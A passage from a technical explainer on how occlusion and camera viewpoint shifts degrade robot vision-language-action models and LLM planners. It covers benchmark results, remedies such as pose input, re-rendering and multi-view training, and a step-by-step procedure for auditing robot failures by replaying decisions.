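| Mind-VLA, with training on the target's full 3D shape | 67% | 54% |

OpenVLA lost three-quarters of its successes, and Seer and Mind-VLA's comparison model lost about half, despite the wrist camera. Some of these failures may have happened because the occluder was in the arm's way, since any contact between the two counted as a failure. But obstruction alone is unlikely to explain the comparison model's larger loss, because Mind-VLA lost much less with the same architecture and differed only in what it learned about geometry.

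*EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing control. One robot arm held the camera and another did the grasping. With the camera fixed where a pencil case or a book partly hid the target, the robot picked up a soft toy in 35% of trials and a towel in 45%. When the camera arm first moved to where it could see the target, success rose to 85% and 90%. The pencil case or book stayed on the table in both conditions, so most of the loss must have come from the blocked view. This robot used a simpler policy than a VLA. It located a few points on the target in one image and planned the grasp from them. When the view was blocked, it often placed those points on the object in front and reached for the wrong spot.

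VLAs can make a similar mistake. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a real robot whose vision software merged a mustard bottle with the mayonnaise bottle in front of it. The wrist camera located the mustard correctly, but the policy had no way to favour the better view.

Suh and colleagues also blacked out whole cameras on a real arm running π0.5, as might happen if a worker's hand covered the lens. The robot put a block into a bowl in all ten trials with normal images, in nine with the fixed camera black, and in none with the wrist camera black. In two of the nine successes, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, so an auditor should count unwanted contact as well as completed tasks.

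### When the robot's own arm is in the way

The robot's own arm often blocks the view when precision matters most. As the table-clearing robot reaches for a cup, its forearm may come between the camera and the cup during the last few centimetres. Li and colleagues name the arm as a cause of occlusion and show a run in which a drawer, an occluder and the arm together hide a bowl, but they never vary how much the arm hides, and neither do any of the real-robot tests above. Suh and colleagues made parts of the robot invisible, but this tests whether the model needs to see its own arm, not what happens when the arm covers an object.

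Their method could still measure how much of the target the arm hides. In simulation, an engineer can render each frame with and without the arm and count the target's pixels in both. The severity formula then gives the hidden share for each frame. On a real robot, the engineer can stop the arm partway through a reach, take a picture, move the arm aside without disturbing the cup, and take another. If severity is high only near the end of a reach and the robot's misses also happen there, the arm is a likely cause.

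### Never seen and no longer seen

A robot that has never seen the target has to guess its location from general knowledge, such as that cups are often behind boxes on a messy table. If the robot saw the target before something hid it, the earlier images show where it was, but the robot needs some memory to use them.

LIBERO-Occ and the real-robot tests with physical occluders hide targets from the start, but only partly. In one of the real-robot tasks in *AWAM* (2026), by contrast, a box initially hides a green block from the robot's cameras.

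In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the language-model planner GPT-6 Astra had to pick up a corkscrew using images from the right wrist camera only. The corkscrew was out of view at first, so the model swept and tilted the right arm until it found the corkscrew, then grasped it with the left hand. The instructions had advised using an idle wrist camera in this way. The run took 38 model calls. An earlier attempt at the same layout, with a smaller budget, had failed. Du and colleagues measured 31.9 seconds per decision for this model elsewhere, and at that rate 38 calls would take about 20 minutes.

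Objects the robot has already seen cause a different error. In *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models*, Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel (2026) describe a simulated robot putting away several similar objects. Once the first is in place and out of sight, a model without memory may have no record of putting it away and try to grasp a similar object again. π0's success rate fell from 55% with one object to 25% with two, while that of their own model, which keeps a running memory, fell from 82.5% to 77.5%.

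The longer task alone could explain the drop for π0. If π0 had an independent 55% chance of success with each object, it would handle two in a row 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of the time, and with 40 trials, its 25% success rate is not clearly different from that. On a real arm, the model with memory succeeded in 17 of 25 trials, but the researchers didn't test any other model there or a version of the task in which the first object stayed visible.

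An object can also block the camera partway through a task. Luo and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in which an object blocked the robot's only camera at the start and at two fixed points in the task, and the operator moved the camera to see past it. π0.5 succeeded in 42% of simulated trials when the occlusions followed the same schedule and 4% when they came at unexpected times. The trials with unexpected timing also had more occlusions, so timing may not explain the whole drop. With no occluder, π0.5 succeeded in only 13% of trials, presumably because it had never trained on an unobstructed task, so a score from clear scenes is a fair baseline only if the model has trained on them.

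The robot's earlier observations also go out of date. If the table-clearing robot's arm hides a cup for 10 seconds, and the chance that somebody takes it is the same as before, the robot's belief that the cup is still there should fall from 0.96 to 0.57. That is slightly below its belief of 0.6 that there was a cup behind the box, where it had never seen one.

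## What happens when the camera is moved or mounted at an unusual angle

A robot can also fail to pick up a cup that is in plain view. If someone bumps the camera and it turns 5 degrees, the cup stays in the image but appears in a different place. A VLA trained with the camera at its old angle may then send the gripper to the wrong spot. A viewpoint shift is a difference in the camera's position or angle between training and use.

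### Why a VLA depends on its camera's position

An image shows where a cup is relative to the camera, while most VLAs output motions relative to the robot's base, such as 3 cm forward and 1 cm to the left. Converting between these coordinates requires knowing the camera's position and angle relative to the base. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* that a standard VLA doesn't receive this information. The model has to learn it from its training examples. If the camera never moves during training, the model can learn that a cup at a certain place in the image always calls for the same motion, which is true only for that camera position.

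In one example, π0 learned a set of simulated tasks from a single camera view and succeeded 65.3% of the time from that view. After the camera was rotated by 15 degrees, its success rate fell to 6.3%, although everything it needed was still visible.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found another sign that models memorise positions. Several VLAs did almost as well as before when extra objects were added to the table, but much worse when the target was in a new place.

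A language-model planner can have the same problem through its tools. The software that gives *SOLVE*'s planner the 3D position of a pixel, for example, would normally rely on a stored record of where the camera is. If the camera has turned since the last calibration, the planner can identify a cup correctly and still receive the wrong position. Recalibrating the camera fixes this without retraining.

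### How far a small turn moves the target

Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle θ and the model interprets the image as if nothing had changed. An object at distance D then seems to have moved by

shift = D × tan θ

For an object 0.8 m away and a turn of 5 degrees, the shift is 0.8 × 0.087 = 0.07 m, or 7 cm. The gripper in the earlier grasping example had a margin of 1 cm on either side of the cup, and at this distance a turn of 0.7 degrees causes a shift that large.

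A small turn of the camera is easy to overlook in the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a 5-degree turn moves objects near the centre by about 17 pixels, slightly more than the width of one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches.

Tilting the camera up or down can do more damage if the model judges distance by how high an object appears in the image. For a camera at height h above the table and an object at horizontal distance D, a small tilt of θ radians changes the apparent distance by about

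error = θ × (h² + D²) ÷ h

The table-clearing robot's camera is 15 cm above the tabletop. If the camera tilts by one degree (0.0175 radians), the apparent distance to a cup 130 cm away changes by about 20 cm. With the camera 100 cm above the tabletop, the error would be about 5 cm, so low cameras need firmer mounts.

These calculations assume that the model maps each image position to a fixed motion. A real VLA receives new images as the arm approaches the cup. If the gripper is also in view, the model can compare its position with the cup's, since both have shifted in the image. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the actual loss on a real arm. They recorded demonstrations from five camera positions, then rotated three of the cameras around the robot's base. Each figure is an average over 300 trials, and the robot had no wrist camera.

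| Model | Original positions | Rotated 5° | Rotated 10° | Rotated 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |

The cameras here moved along an arc instead of turning on the spot, so the 7 cm figure doesn't apply directly. A model that still used the old angle would misplace an object 50 cm from the base by about 4 cm after a 5-degree rotation and by 13 cm after 15 degrees. A 4 cm error is enough to miss most cups, yet both models kept at least 80% of their successes at 5 degrees, so they must have corrected for part of the shift. At 15 degrees, they lost about three-quarters of their successes.

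### Moving the camera in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus is the most widely used test of this kind. Fei and colleagues built it by varying seven conditions in LIBERO's simulated tasks, including lighting, the wording of instructions and the camera. Of its 10,030 tasks, 1,599 change the main camera, which views the scene from outside, and leave the wrist camera unchanged.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three kinds of camera change, using a version of π0.5 that was trained only with the original camera and had no wrist view. The model succeeded in 91.1% of trials when the camera didn't change.

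| What changes | Range | Tasks | π0.5, main camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the scene | 1.01 to 2 times the original | 313 | 1.1% |
| Position around the scene | 15 to 75 degrees | 992 | 13.2% |
| Direction, from the same position | 2 to 10 degrees | 294 | 45.7% |

Turning the camera by at most 10 degrees halved the success rate. Changing its distance and position lowered success more, partly because these were varied over wider ranges. An accidental knock would rarely move a camera 75 degrees around a table, so the overall camera score is a better guide to how a robot would perform when installed in a new place than to how it would perform after someone bumped the camera bracket.

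Fei and colleagues tested ten models, with these results:

| Model | Original camera | Changed camera | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 39.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6% | 57.9% | 39.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 78.5 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.4 |
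| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 90.9 |
| NORA | 87.9% | 4.0% | 83.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 75.4 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 78.8 |

Of the six models that started above 90%, three fell below 30% and the other three kept a success rate of 58% to 60%. π0-FAST, which started lower, did best of all. Later papers often summarise these results as a fall from over 90% to below 30%, which is correct for only the first three models. The figures here come from the researchers' first analysis. Scores on the published benchmark, which leaves out tasks that most models solved, are usually a few points lower.

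### Which models resist better

Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one with a wrist camera and one without, had success rates less than 2 points apart with the original main camera view. When that view was changed, the version with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time and the other 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. These models evidently relied heavily on the wrist view, which LIBERO-Plus never changes.

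But a wrist camera can move too. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyCamVLA* that shifting it by 3 cm can halve the success rate. On LIBERO's longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 49.0% of trials on average when they moved the main camera and in 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. Adding a wrist camera thus protects a robot from changes to the main camera but makes it depend on the wrist mount, which is more likely to be hit during work.

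Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data, and give π0 and π0-FAST as examples, but the camera results support this only weakly. The two models differ mainly in how they encode actions, yet π0-FAST succeeded 66.4% of the time and π0 only 15.8%. Experiments that change the training views and keep the model the same provide better evidence.

A model with a good overall score may still handle a moved camera poorly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest overall score on LIBERO-Plus among the models it compares, 87.8%, but only 60.9% under camera changes, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% under camera changes for a model that predicts motions in a local frame of reference chosen from the current image rather than in the robot's fixed coordinates. Builders should check the score under camera changes and whether the model had a wrist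 camera.

Changes can also worsen each other's effects. When Fei and colleagues applied two at once, such as a new camera position and different lighting, OpenVLA-OFT generally succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects were independent. A robot that moves to a new room will usually face several changes together.

### Cameras near the floor

Robot dogs and floor robots carry their cameras at a height from which people rarely take pictures. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this low viewpoint in *Ground-level Viewpoint Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*. Their robots had to follow instructions such as "go through the door and stop in front of the blue couch", and succeeded if they stopped within 3 metres of the goal. The models came from earlier research and had been trained on images taken about 1.7 m above the floor, roughly a person's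 eye level. The table shows success rates in simulated buildings that were not in the training data.

| Navigation model | Eye level | Low camera, no retraining | Low camera, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 32% | 19% | 22% |
| RecurrentBert | 44% | 23% | 37% |
| BEVBert | 59% | 27% | 47% |
| ETPNav | 57% | 21% | 52% |

The low camera represented the one on a small robot dog about 30 cm tall, but according to the paper, some training images were rendered from a height of 80 cm. So it's hard to tell how much performance a robot with a camera at 60 cm would lose.

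Retraining can help a model recognise landmarks from below, but it can't reveal a doorway hidden behind a sofa. Retraining recovered 31 of the 36 points ETPNav lost, so unfamiliarity with the low view probably caused most of that drop. It recovered 20 of the 32 points BEVBert lost. Retraining on new images also doesn't change the instructions, in which people described what they could see from their own height.

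ETPNav has two parts. The first uses depth images to propose places the robot could go next, and the second chooses among them by comparing them with the instruction. Retraining only the first part raised the success rate from 21% to 39%, while retraining only the second raised it to 32%. When a robot that sits low to the ground doesn't follow an instruction, the first part may never have proposed the right direction.

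Li and colleagues' own system, GVNav, gives more weight to earlier, unobstructed views of a place and trains on about 22 times as many examples of where a robot can go. It reached 55%. On a real Xiaomi robot dog, with 100 instructions across four rooms, GVNav succeeded 33% of the time on average, compared with 24% for ETPNav. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance. Two models that use a single forward view instead of a full panorama never succeeded.

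These are specialised navigation models, and there is much less evidence on general vision-language models. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) introduces a simulator for comparing navigation on humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots, since most earlier benchmarks ignored the robot's body. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) tested three general models on single images from robots' cameras, asking how dangerous the robot's closeness to people was. Only one, a Qwen model, could detect high danger, and the other two almost always missed it. The paper recommends repeating the test with more powerful models. It doesn't show that camera height caused these misses, which would require images of the same scene from different heights.

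A builder can test how camera angle affects the planner by photographing the same tables from 60 cm and from 150 cm and asking the same questions about both images. If the questions cover only objects visible in both, any difference in the answers comes from the angle and not from hidden objects.

### What each remedy requires

If a camera has only slipped, the easiest fix is to put it back, using marks on the mount or a saved reference image. If it can't return to its training position, the choice of method depends largely on what the robot can supply while it runs. Huang and colleagues compare the main families of methods on this basis, and the table adapts their comparison to the remedies below.

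| Remedy | Needed while the robot runs | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training on varied views | Nothing extra | Demonstrations seen from many positions |
| Telling the model the camera's pose | An accurate, up-to-date pose for each camera | Training data with recorded poses |
| Re-rendering the image | Accurate poses and a second network | Sometimes extra images to adapt that network |
| Having the model estimate the pose | About 1 ms of computation | Demonstrations from several calibrated cameras |
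| Penalising inconsistent actions | Nothing extra | Simultaneous images from two or more cameras |

### Training on varied views

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied conditions, about a fifth of them with changed cameras. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training cameras were only 5 degrees away from the test cameras, so the result shows how well the method works when training covers almost the same camera positions as the test.

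Training on several camera positions helps less when those positions are farther apart. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained π0 in simulation on camera positions spread over a half-circle and tested it at positions in between. It succeeded 33.2% of the time when the training positions were 15 degrees apart, 25.5% at 30 degrees and 16.8% at 45 degrees.

Training on new views can also make a model perform worse from its original view. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with the main camera in 50 positions, which raised its average success under camera shifts from 69.9% to 87.2%. But for the smallest shifts, success fell from 92.4% to 87.6%, and on long tasks the model gradually got worse from its original view. Training with varied views of only one task lowered success from new views on the other nine tasks.

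Training a model on changed camera views can make it less successful from the original view, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest a way to avoid this. After fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus's public camera data, π0.5 succeeded 78.7% of the time from the original view, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on that view alone. When they instead fine-tuned it on demonstrations with each moment rendered from both the original camera and a changed one, success from the original view was 93.6%. The two datasets also differed in other ways, but keeping the original view in the training data seems a sensible precaution.

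### Telling the model where the camera is

A camera's pose, also called its extrinsics, is its position and angle. Its intrinsics, such as focal length, determine how the lens projects the scene onto the image. Together they give the direction in space that corresponds to each pixel, so a model that receives them doesn't have to infer how the image relates to the robot. *Ego2Robot* (2026), for example, adds both to the visual features inside its VLA. Other methods use the pose outside the network to convert the model's motions from the camera's coordinates into the robot's.

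Li, Jiang and colleagues tested how much an exact pose helps when software uses it for that conversion. π0's success at new positions rose from 33.2% to 52.3% when training positions were 15 degrees apart, and from 16.8% to 26.3% when they were 45 degrees apart. With a correct pose, the robot can work out which way to move, but the model still has to recognise objects from an unfamiliar side, which is probably what limits it when training views are sparse.

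The pose must also stay correct. If the camera turns by 5 degrees and the software keeps using the old pose, the 7 cm error returns. This remedy works better for a robot that can measure its camera's position continuously, for example with printed markers on the table, than for one whose camera might slip unnoticed.

Giving a model general 3D information does not protect it from every camera change. Heo and colleagues tested GeoAware-VLA, which uses features from a network that infers 3D structure from several images. It succeeded 86.1% of the time after changes to the main camera, but only 5.2% on long tasks after changes to the wrist camera. They suspect that the model had learned to represent space relative to the wrist camera's view.

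### Re-rendering the image from the old position

AnyCamVLA leaves the VLA unchanged and alters its input. A second network takes the current images and the poses of the current and original cameras, and generates the images that the original cameras would have taken. The VLA then works from these images.

| Average success in simulation | Without re-rendering | With re-rendering |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, small shift of the main camera | 92.4% | 96.4% |
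| π0.5, medium shift | 72.2% | 94.8% |
| π0.5, large shift | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, large shift | 46.2% | 77.8% |
| π0.5, wrist camera moved, long tasks | 28.6% | 88.6% |

Success depended heavily on the quality of the generated images. On the long tasks with a moved main camera, π0.5 succeeded 49.0% of the time without help. Warping the image as if the whole scene were flat reduced this to 31.7%, because cups and boxes stick up from the table. The rendering network also lowered success at first, to 33.2%, because it had learned from video of real rooms and the simulator looked different. After Heo and colleagues adapted it with images of 491 simulated scenes, success rose to 88.6%. Those images took little effort to produce because they needed no robot demonstrations.

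The network worked on a real arm without this adaptation. When Heo and colleagues moved one of the robot's two cameras, the success rate across four tasks stayed close to what it was with the original views. But the other camera stayed in place, and the robot performed each task only ten times.

Generating two images took 37 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. This would add almost 30% to the 127 milliseconds that Wu and colleagues measured from image to motion for one VLA. The method also needs accurate poses, and Heo and colleagues warn that it can fail when it has only one camera far from the original position, or when large areas are hidden. If no camera sees a cup, the network has to guess what is there, so an auditor should save the real images as well as the generated ones.

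### Letting the model work out the pose

Li, Jiang and colleagues designed CamVLA for cameras that move without anyone measuring where they have gone. The model makes two predictions from one image: how the gripper should move as seen from the camera, and where the camera is relative to the robot's base. Simple geometry then combines them:

motion in the robot's coordinates = R × motion in the camera's coordinates

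R is a rotation that depends only on the camera's angle, not its position, because "10 cm to the left" means the same from 1 m away as from 2 m. The model can therefore badly misjudge the camera's position without affecting the motion. If it misjudges the angle by 9 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends about 1.6 cm off, which the model can try to correct using the next image.

In simulation, CamVLA raised π0's success rate at new camera positions from 33.2% to 51.4%, almost as high as with the exact camera pose. The table shows the results on the real arm, with the same tasks and rotations as before.

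| Model | Original positions | Rotated 5° | Rotated 10° | Rotated 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

CamVLA did better than the standard models at every angle, but it already led by about 16 points before any camera moved, and that lead hardly changed as the cameras rotated. With or without CamVLA, the models lost between 47 and 50 points when the cameras were rotated 15 degrees from their original positions. The method seems to help a VLA learn from several cameras, but it is less clear that it helps the VLA cope with a new camera position.

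After a 5-degree rotation, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's angle was off by 4.7 degrees on average, about the same error as an estimate of no rotation would give. After a 15-degree rotation, it was off by 9.4 degrees, so the estimate reflected part of the change.

At deployment, CamVLA needs only an ordinary image and takes about 1 millisecond longer than π0. Training requires demonstrations from several cameras with known poses. Its developers haven't tested it with a wrist camera, and they report that it struggles with large shifts and with tasks that need high precision.

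### Penalising different actions for the same scene

Huang and colleagues' method, like varied training, changes only how the model is trained. The model receives images of the same moment from two cameras. The cup and the robot are in the same physical positions in both images, so the correct action is also the same. The method keeps the ordinary comparison of each predicted action with the demonstrated one and adds a penalty when the two predictions differ.

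For example, suppose the correct value for one part of an action is 10. If the model predicts 9 from one camera and 11 from the other, the average squared error is 1. If it predicts 11 from both, the average squared error is also 1, so ordinary training treats the two cases as equally good. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the penalty raises the total in the first case to about 2.8 and leaves the second at 1. The model therefore has a stronger reason to remove errors that depend on the camera. (In π0.5, the penalty applies to the model's refinement steps, not to the finished action.)

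On LIBERO-Plus's camera tasks, training on paired views gave 79.8% success without the penalty and 87.2% with it. Success from the original view stayed about the same. When the researchers deliberately paired images from different moments, success fell to 25.8%, because the penalty pushed the model towards the same action in situations that called for different ones. All these tests excluded the wrist camera, so the scores aren't comparable with most others on LIBERO-Plus.

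They also trained a real arm with three fixed cameras and tested it with one camera at a time in three new positions. Successes rose from 48 to 67 out of 90 trials. The arm closed a laptop every time, but it still failed to take headphones off a stand in 16 of 30 trials, often because the new view hid the thin headband or made its distance hard to judge.

The method needs images taken at exactly the same moment, which rules out most existing single-camera recordings. The evidence on camera height is mixed. On the real arm, the penalty helped most with a higher camera that looked down more steeply, where successes rose from 11 to 20 out of 30. In simulation, however, the penalty made the model worse at a 15-degree change in elevation when training had included a change of only 8 degrees. The table-clearing robot's camera is much lower than those in most training data, so its builder should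 record demonstrations from 60 cm instead of relying on the penalty to make up for the difference.

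## Finding out whether the camera caused a bad decision

When the table-clearing robot leaves a cup behind, a box may have hidden the cup, someone may have put it down after the last frame, or the model may have failed to recognise it from a height of 60 cm. The model may also have recognised the cup and wrongly decided to leave it, or correctly decided to clear it before the robot dropped it. A second camera would help with only some of these problems, so a builder should find out which problem occurred before buying one.

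### Why a score can't locate the fault

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November 2026, tested nine language models on 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. According to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news outlet, the models tried the jobs in two set-ups. With freely moving grippers and a camera that could change position, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With a simulated Astribot S1, whose body and two arms limit how it can move, no model completed any.

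A robot's body can block its own view and limit where its cameras can go, but it also limits what the grippers can reach. View and reach changed together, so the drop from five jobs to none doesn't show how much of the loss came from seeing and how much from moving. Testing free grippers with the robot's own cameras, and the robot's body with the free camera, would separate the two effects.

Errors of every kind also compound over long jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 single operations (57.5%) when each began with everything already in place. At that rate, it would complete five in a row about 6% of the time.

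The software around the model matters too. Dai and colleagues tested the same models with different harnesses, the programs that pass images, tools and history to a model. GPT-6 Astra built 50% of the simulated LEGO structures correctly with one harness and 10% with another. On real arms, Robocurve, a company that studies robot safety, gave Astra new control tools that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at a time. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra then stood three bottles upright in ten of ten attempts, up from five, and that the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. An auditor who had seen only the five failures with the old tools might have blamed the cameras.

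A model's overall score also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, because it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge. It struggled with precise movements, and might have lost the lead if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that required them. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,156 tasks and 47 robots, so an average over all of them is even weaker evidence about any one robot's camera.

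Varying one thing at a time is more informative. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave language models several levels of control, starting with direct motor commands. If a model fails with motor commands but succeeds with simpler controls, using the same robot and images, the camera is probably not the main problem.

### What to keep in the log

To trace a failure to a decision, an auditor needs a log of the exact images the model received, after any shrinking, and the time the camera took each one. The log should also contain the text the model received, its reply and the result of the action. The robot should save the camera's full-rate recording separately, because that is the only record of what happened between the frames the model received.

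It also helps if the model describes what it sees before it plans. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes failed episodes in this form, with separate fields for the visual description, the reasoning, the plan and whether each action succeeded. In one episode, the task was to put away a pan with an apple in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro listed a fridge, a table, cabinets and part of an oven, and its first action was to find a pan. The description didn't mention a pan, so searching for one made sense. If the model had tried to pick up a pan instead, an auditor could have spotted the mismatch without looking at the image.

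These descriptions do not prove what the model used to make its decision. A model can leave a cup out of its description and still reach for the cup correctly. The auditor should therefore compare the description with both the image and the action.

In Dai and colleagues' simulated biology laboratory, a tool records the model's interpretation of the scene together with the camera images that support it. Each image has a version number for the state of the laboratory. If the model bases a decision on version 12 and something moved in version 13, the decision rests on an outdated image.

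### Five signs that the model lacked information

The most direct sign is a confident action involving something the robot hasn't seen. In one of Sharrock and colleagues' tests, the wheeled robot had to go to a person who had left the place marked on its map. It should have noticed that nobody was there and asked where the person had gone. Six models each failed all five attempts, while human operators with the same tools always succeeded.

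Models also report changes that didn't happen. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 open a mechanical puzzle by choosing which of four parts a robot arm should move next. Even in trials where o1 received the exact position of every part as text, it misjudged the result of its last action in about 5% of steps. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that o1 made up changes that the text contradicted.

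A model may declare success too early. In another of Sharrock and colleagues' tests, the robot had to wait for a person to confirm that they had taken the butter it had brought. Grok 4 announced "Butter delivered at your location!" and returned to its dock 6 seconds later, before anyone could reply. Only 3 of the models' 30 attempts at this task succeeded.

Repeating a finished step is another sign. Bagaria and colleagues' robot, for example, could try to put away a second object because it had no record of the first. Zenkri and Brock define a loop as a sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in the same trial. Software can search a log for such sequences.

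Finally, the model may reuse old coordinates after an object has moved. While GPT-6 was assembling simulated LEGO bricks for Dai and colleagues, a two-brick structure drifted by about 21 mm, seven times the position error the benchmark allows in a finished LEGO building. The model dismissed the drift as minor settling and kept using the earlier coordinates. In another case, GPT-6 corrected a drift of 4.34 mm but then relied on its new estimate while the bricks kept drifting. After the supporting bricks had moved by 66 to 73 mm, Claude Opus 5 both declared that it had recovered and planned to place the next brick at the old location.

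All five signs can have causes other than missing images, and the table lists some to rule out.

| Sign | What to search for in the log | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident action on something unseen | An action on an object that no recent description mentions | An incomplete description, or a correct memory of an earlier image |
| Invented change | A reported change that the images or sensors contradict | An error in reasoning, even with the correct state |
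| Success declared too early | A completion message with no later image or reply to support it | Unclear instructions about when the task is complete |
| Finished step repeated | The same sequence of actions twice in one run | A loop in the model's choices, or a sensible retry |
| Old coordinates reused | Coordinates recorded before the object last moved | An image that shows the movement but that the model misjudges |

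The LEGO cases illustrate the last row. The software returned new images after each action, so the model had a chance to notice that the bricks had moved, but it misjudged the size or importance of the change.

Dai and colleagues also counted how often each model recovered from such problems, but their counts are unreliable. Out of ten cases, they list GPT-6 as recovering in four, failing to recover fully in one and missing or misreading the problem in one, for a total of only six. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are five, four and two, for a total of 11. Some of GPT-6's cases may have had no problem to recover from, and one of Opus's may have been counted twice. The individual cases are still useful as examples of the signs, but we can't tell from the percentages how common those signs are.

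### Why reading the log isn't enough

Sharrock and colleagues read the reasoning of all their models and sorted the failures into five groups: using tools, spatial reasoning, social understanding, understanding images and making small movements. They listed image understanding as a common problem for only one of the six models, GPT-5, which might suggest that cameras rarely mattered.

But the groups overlap. The researchers treated the failure to notice that the person was absent as a social failure, though a robot that pointed its camera the wrong way or misread a picture of an empty office would have failed the test in the same way.

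Claude Opus 4.1 had to work out which of three packages contained butter. It identified the right bag as the likely one and tried to get a better view of it. It turned 45 degrees right, then 90 degrees left twice, and reported that it was lost. The missing view started the problem and poor steering made it worse, so either could count as the cause. The researchers scored the run as a failure, although they thought trying to gather more information was a good idea.

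A more dangerous failure happened near stairs. The models often couldn't tell stairs from ramps. One model drove closer to photograph the stairs for a warning and went over the edge because it controlled its movements poorly.

### Replaying the decision

Changing the model's input and asking it to decide again gives stronger evidence than reading its reasoning. *Static and Plugged* (2025) argues that success often depends on a few critical moments in a run, and tests models on images of those moments without running a simulator. An auditor can do the same with a robot's failures:

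1. Find the first wrong decision. If the model wrote "no cups left" at step 4 and drove away at step 9, replay step 4. By step 9, the mistake is part of the history the model receives.
2. Write down which decisions would have been acceptable. If a box hides part of the table, driving round to check is acceptable, and so is asking a person.
3. Run the model ten times on the original input. Its answers can vary even when nothing changes.
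4. Run it ten times with a clear view. On a real robot, move the box to one side, leave the cup where it was and take a new picture from the same camera. Keeping the box on the table keeps the amount of clutter the same.
5. Run it ten times with the original view and denser frames from the full-rate recording. Leave out anything the camera recorded after the model's last image.
6. Run it ten times with the true state in text, such as "A cup stands 10 cm behind the box. Nobody is near the table." List every object in the same way, because a sentence about the cup alone would give away the answer.

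The auditor has to replay the original input first because they have deliberately picked out failures. Suppose the model makes the right choice 70% of the time from a particular image. An auditor who replays only its mistakes with a clear view, and gets the right answer in seven runs out of ten, could easily think the clear view had helped, even though the original image would have done just as well.

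If a clear view fixes the decision, either the cup wasn't visible in the original frame or the model couldn't recognise it there. A person can check which by looking for the cup in that frame. If they find it easily, the likely problem is the angle, the cup's size in the image or the model itself.

The denser frames in step 5 end at the model's last image, so they show what the model missed between sampled images. To measure the effect of latency, the auditor can add the frames between that last image and the start of the action. If the model decides correctly only with these later frames, the relevant change happened while it was computing its original decision.

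One more replay can show whether the model detected that its view was incomplete. The auditor adds the sentence "The camera cannot see behind the box" without mentioning a cup. If the model now sends the robot round to look, it can handle missing information but hadn't detected that any was missing.

There is some evidence that models can handle gaps in what they're shown when the gaps are marked, but camera images don't mark the areas they can't show. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 text maps with question marks for unknown squares. It succeeded in all 100 runs on one map, where it always assumed that it couldn't cross those squares, and in 93 of 100 on a map where the goal lay beyond them.

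A VLA normally can't use a written description of the scene, so the auditor can skip that step of the procedure. The auditor can compare the predicted motion with one from a successful demonstration, for example by checking whether the gripper would end up within 1 cm of the right place. The clear view should come from a camera position the VLA trained on, because an unfamiliar overhead picture could cause a new failure.

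A replay tests only one decision, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have completed the task. If an expensive purchase depends on the result, the builder should also set up the same scene again and let the robot attempt the whole task with the better view.

### Sorting a hundred failures

Suppose the table-clearing robot has failed 100 times, and an auditor replays every bad decision as described above. A replay "fixes" a decision if the model makes an acceptable choice in at least eight of the ten runs. The numbers are invented, and each failure appears in exactly one row.

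| What the auditor finds | Failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was right but the movement failed | 18 | Gripper, arm or motion planner |
| The original input works when rerun | 7 | Chance |
| A clear view fixes it, but denser frames don't | 27 | Hidden object or unfamiliar angle |
| Denser frames fix it, but a clear view doesn't | 12 | Event between frames |
| Either one fixes it | 5 | Brief occlusion, for example by the arm |
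| Only the true state in text fixes it | 16 | Misread images, or a fact that no image shows |
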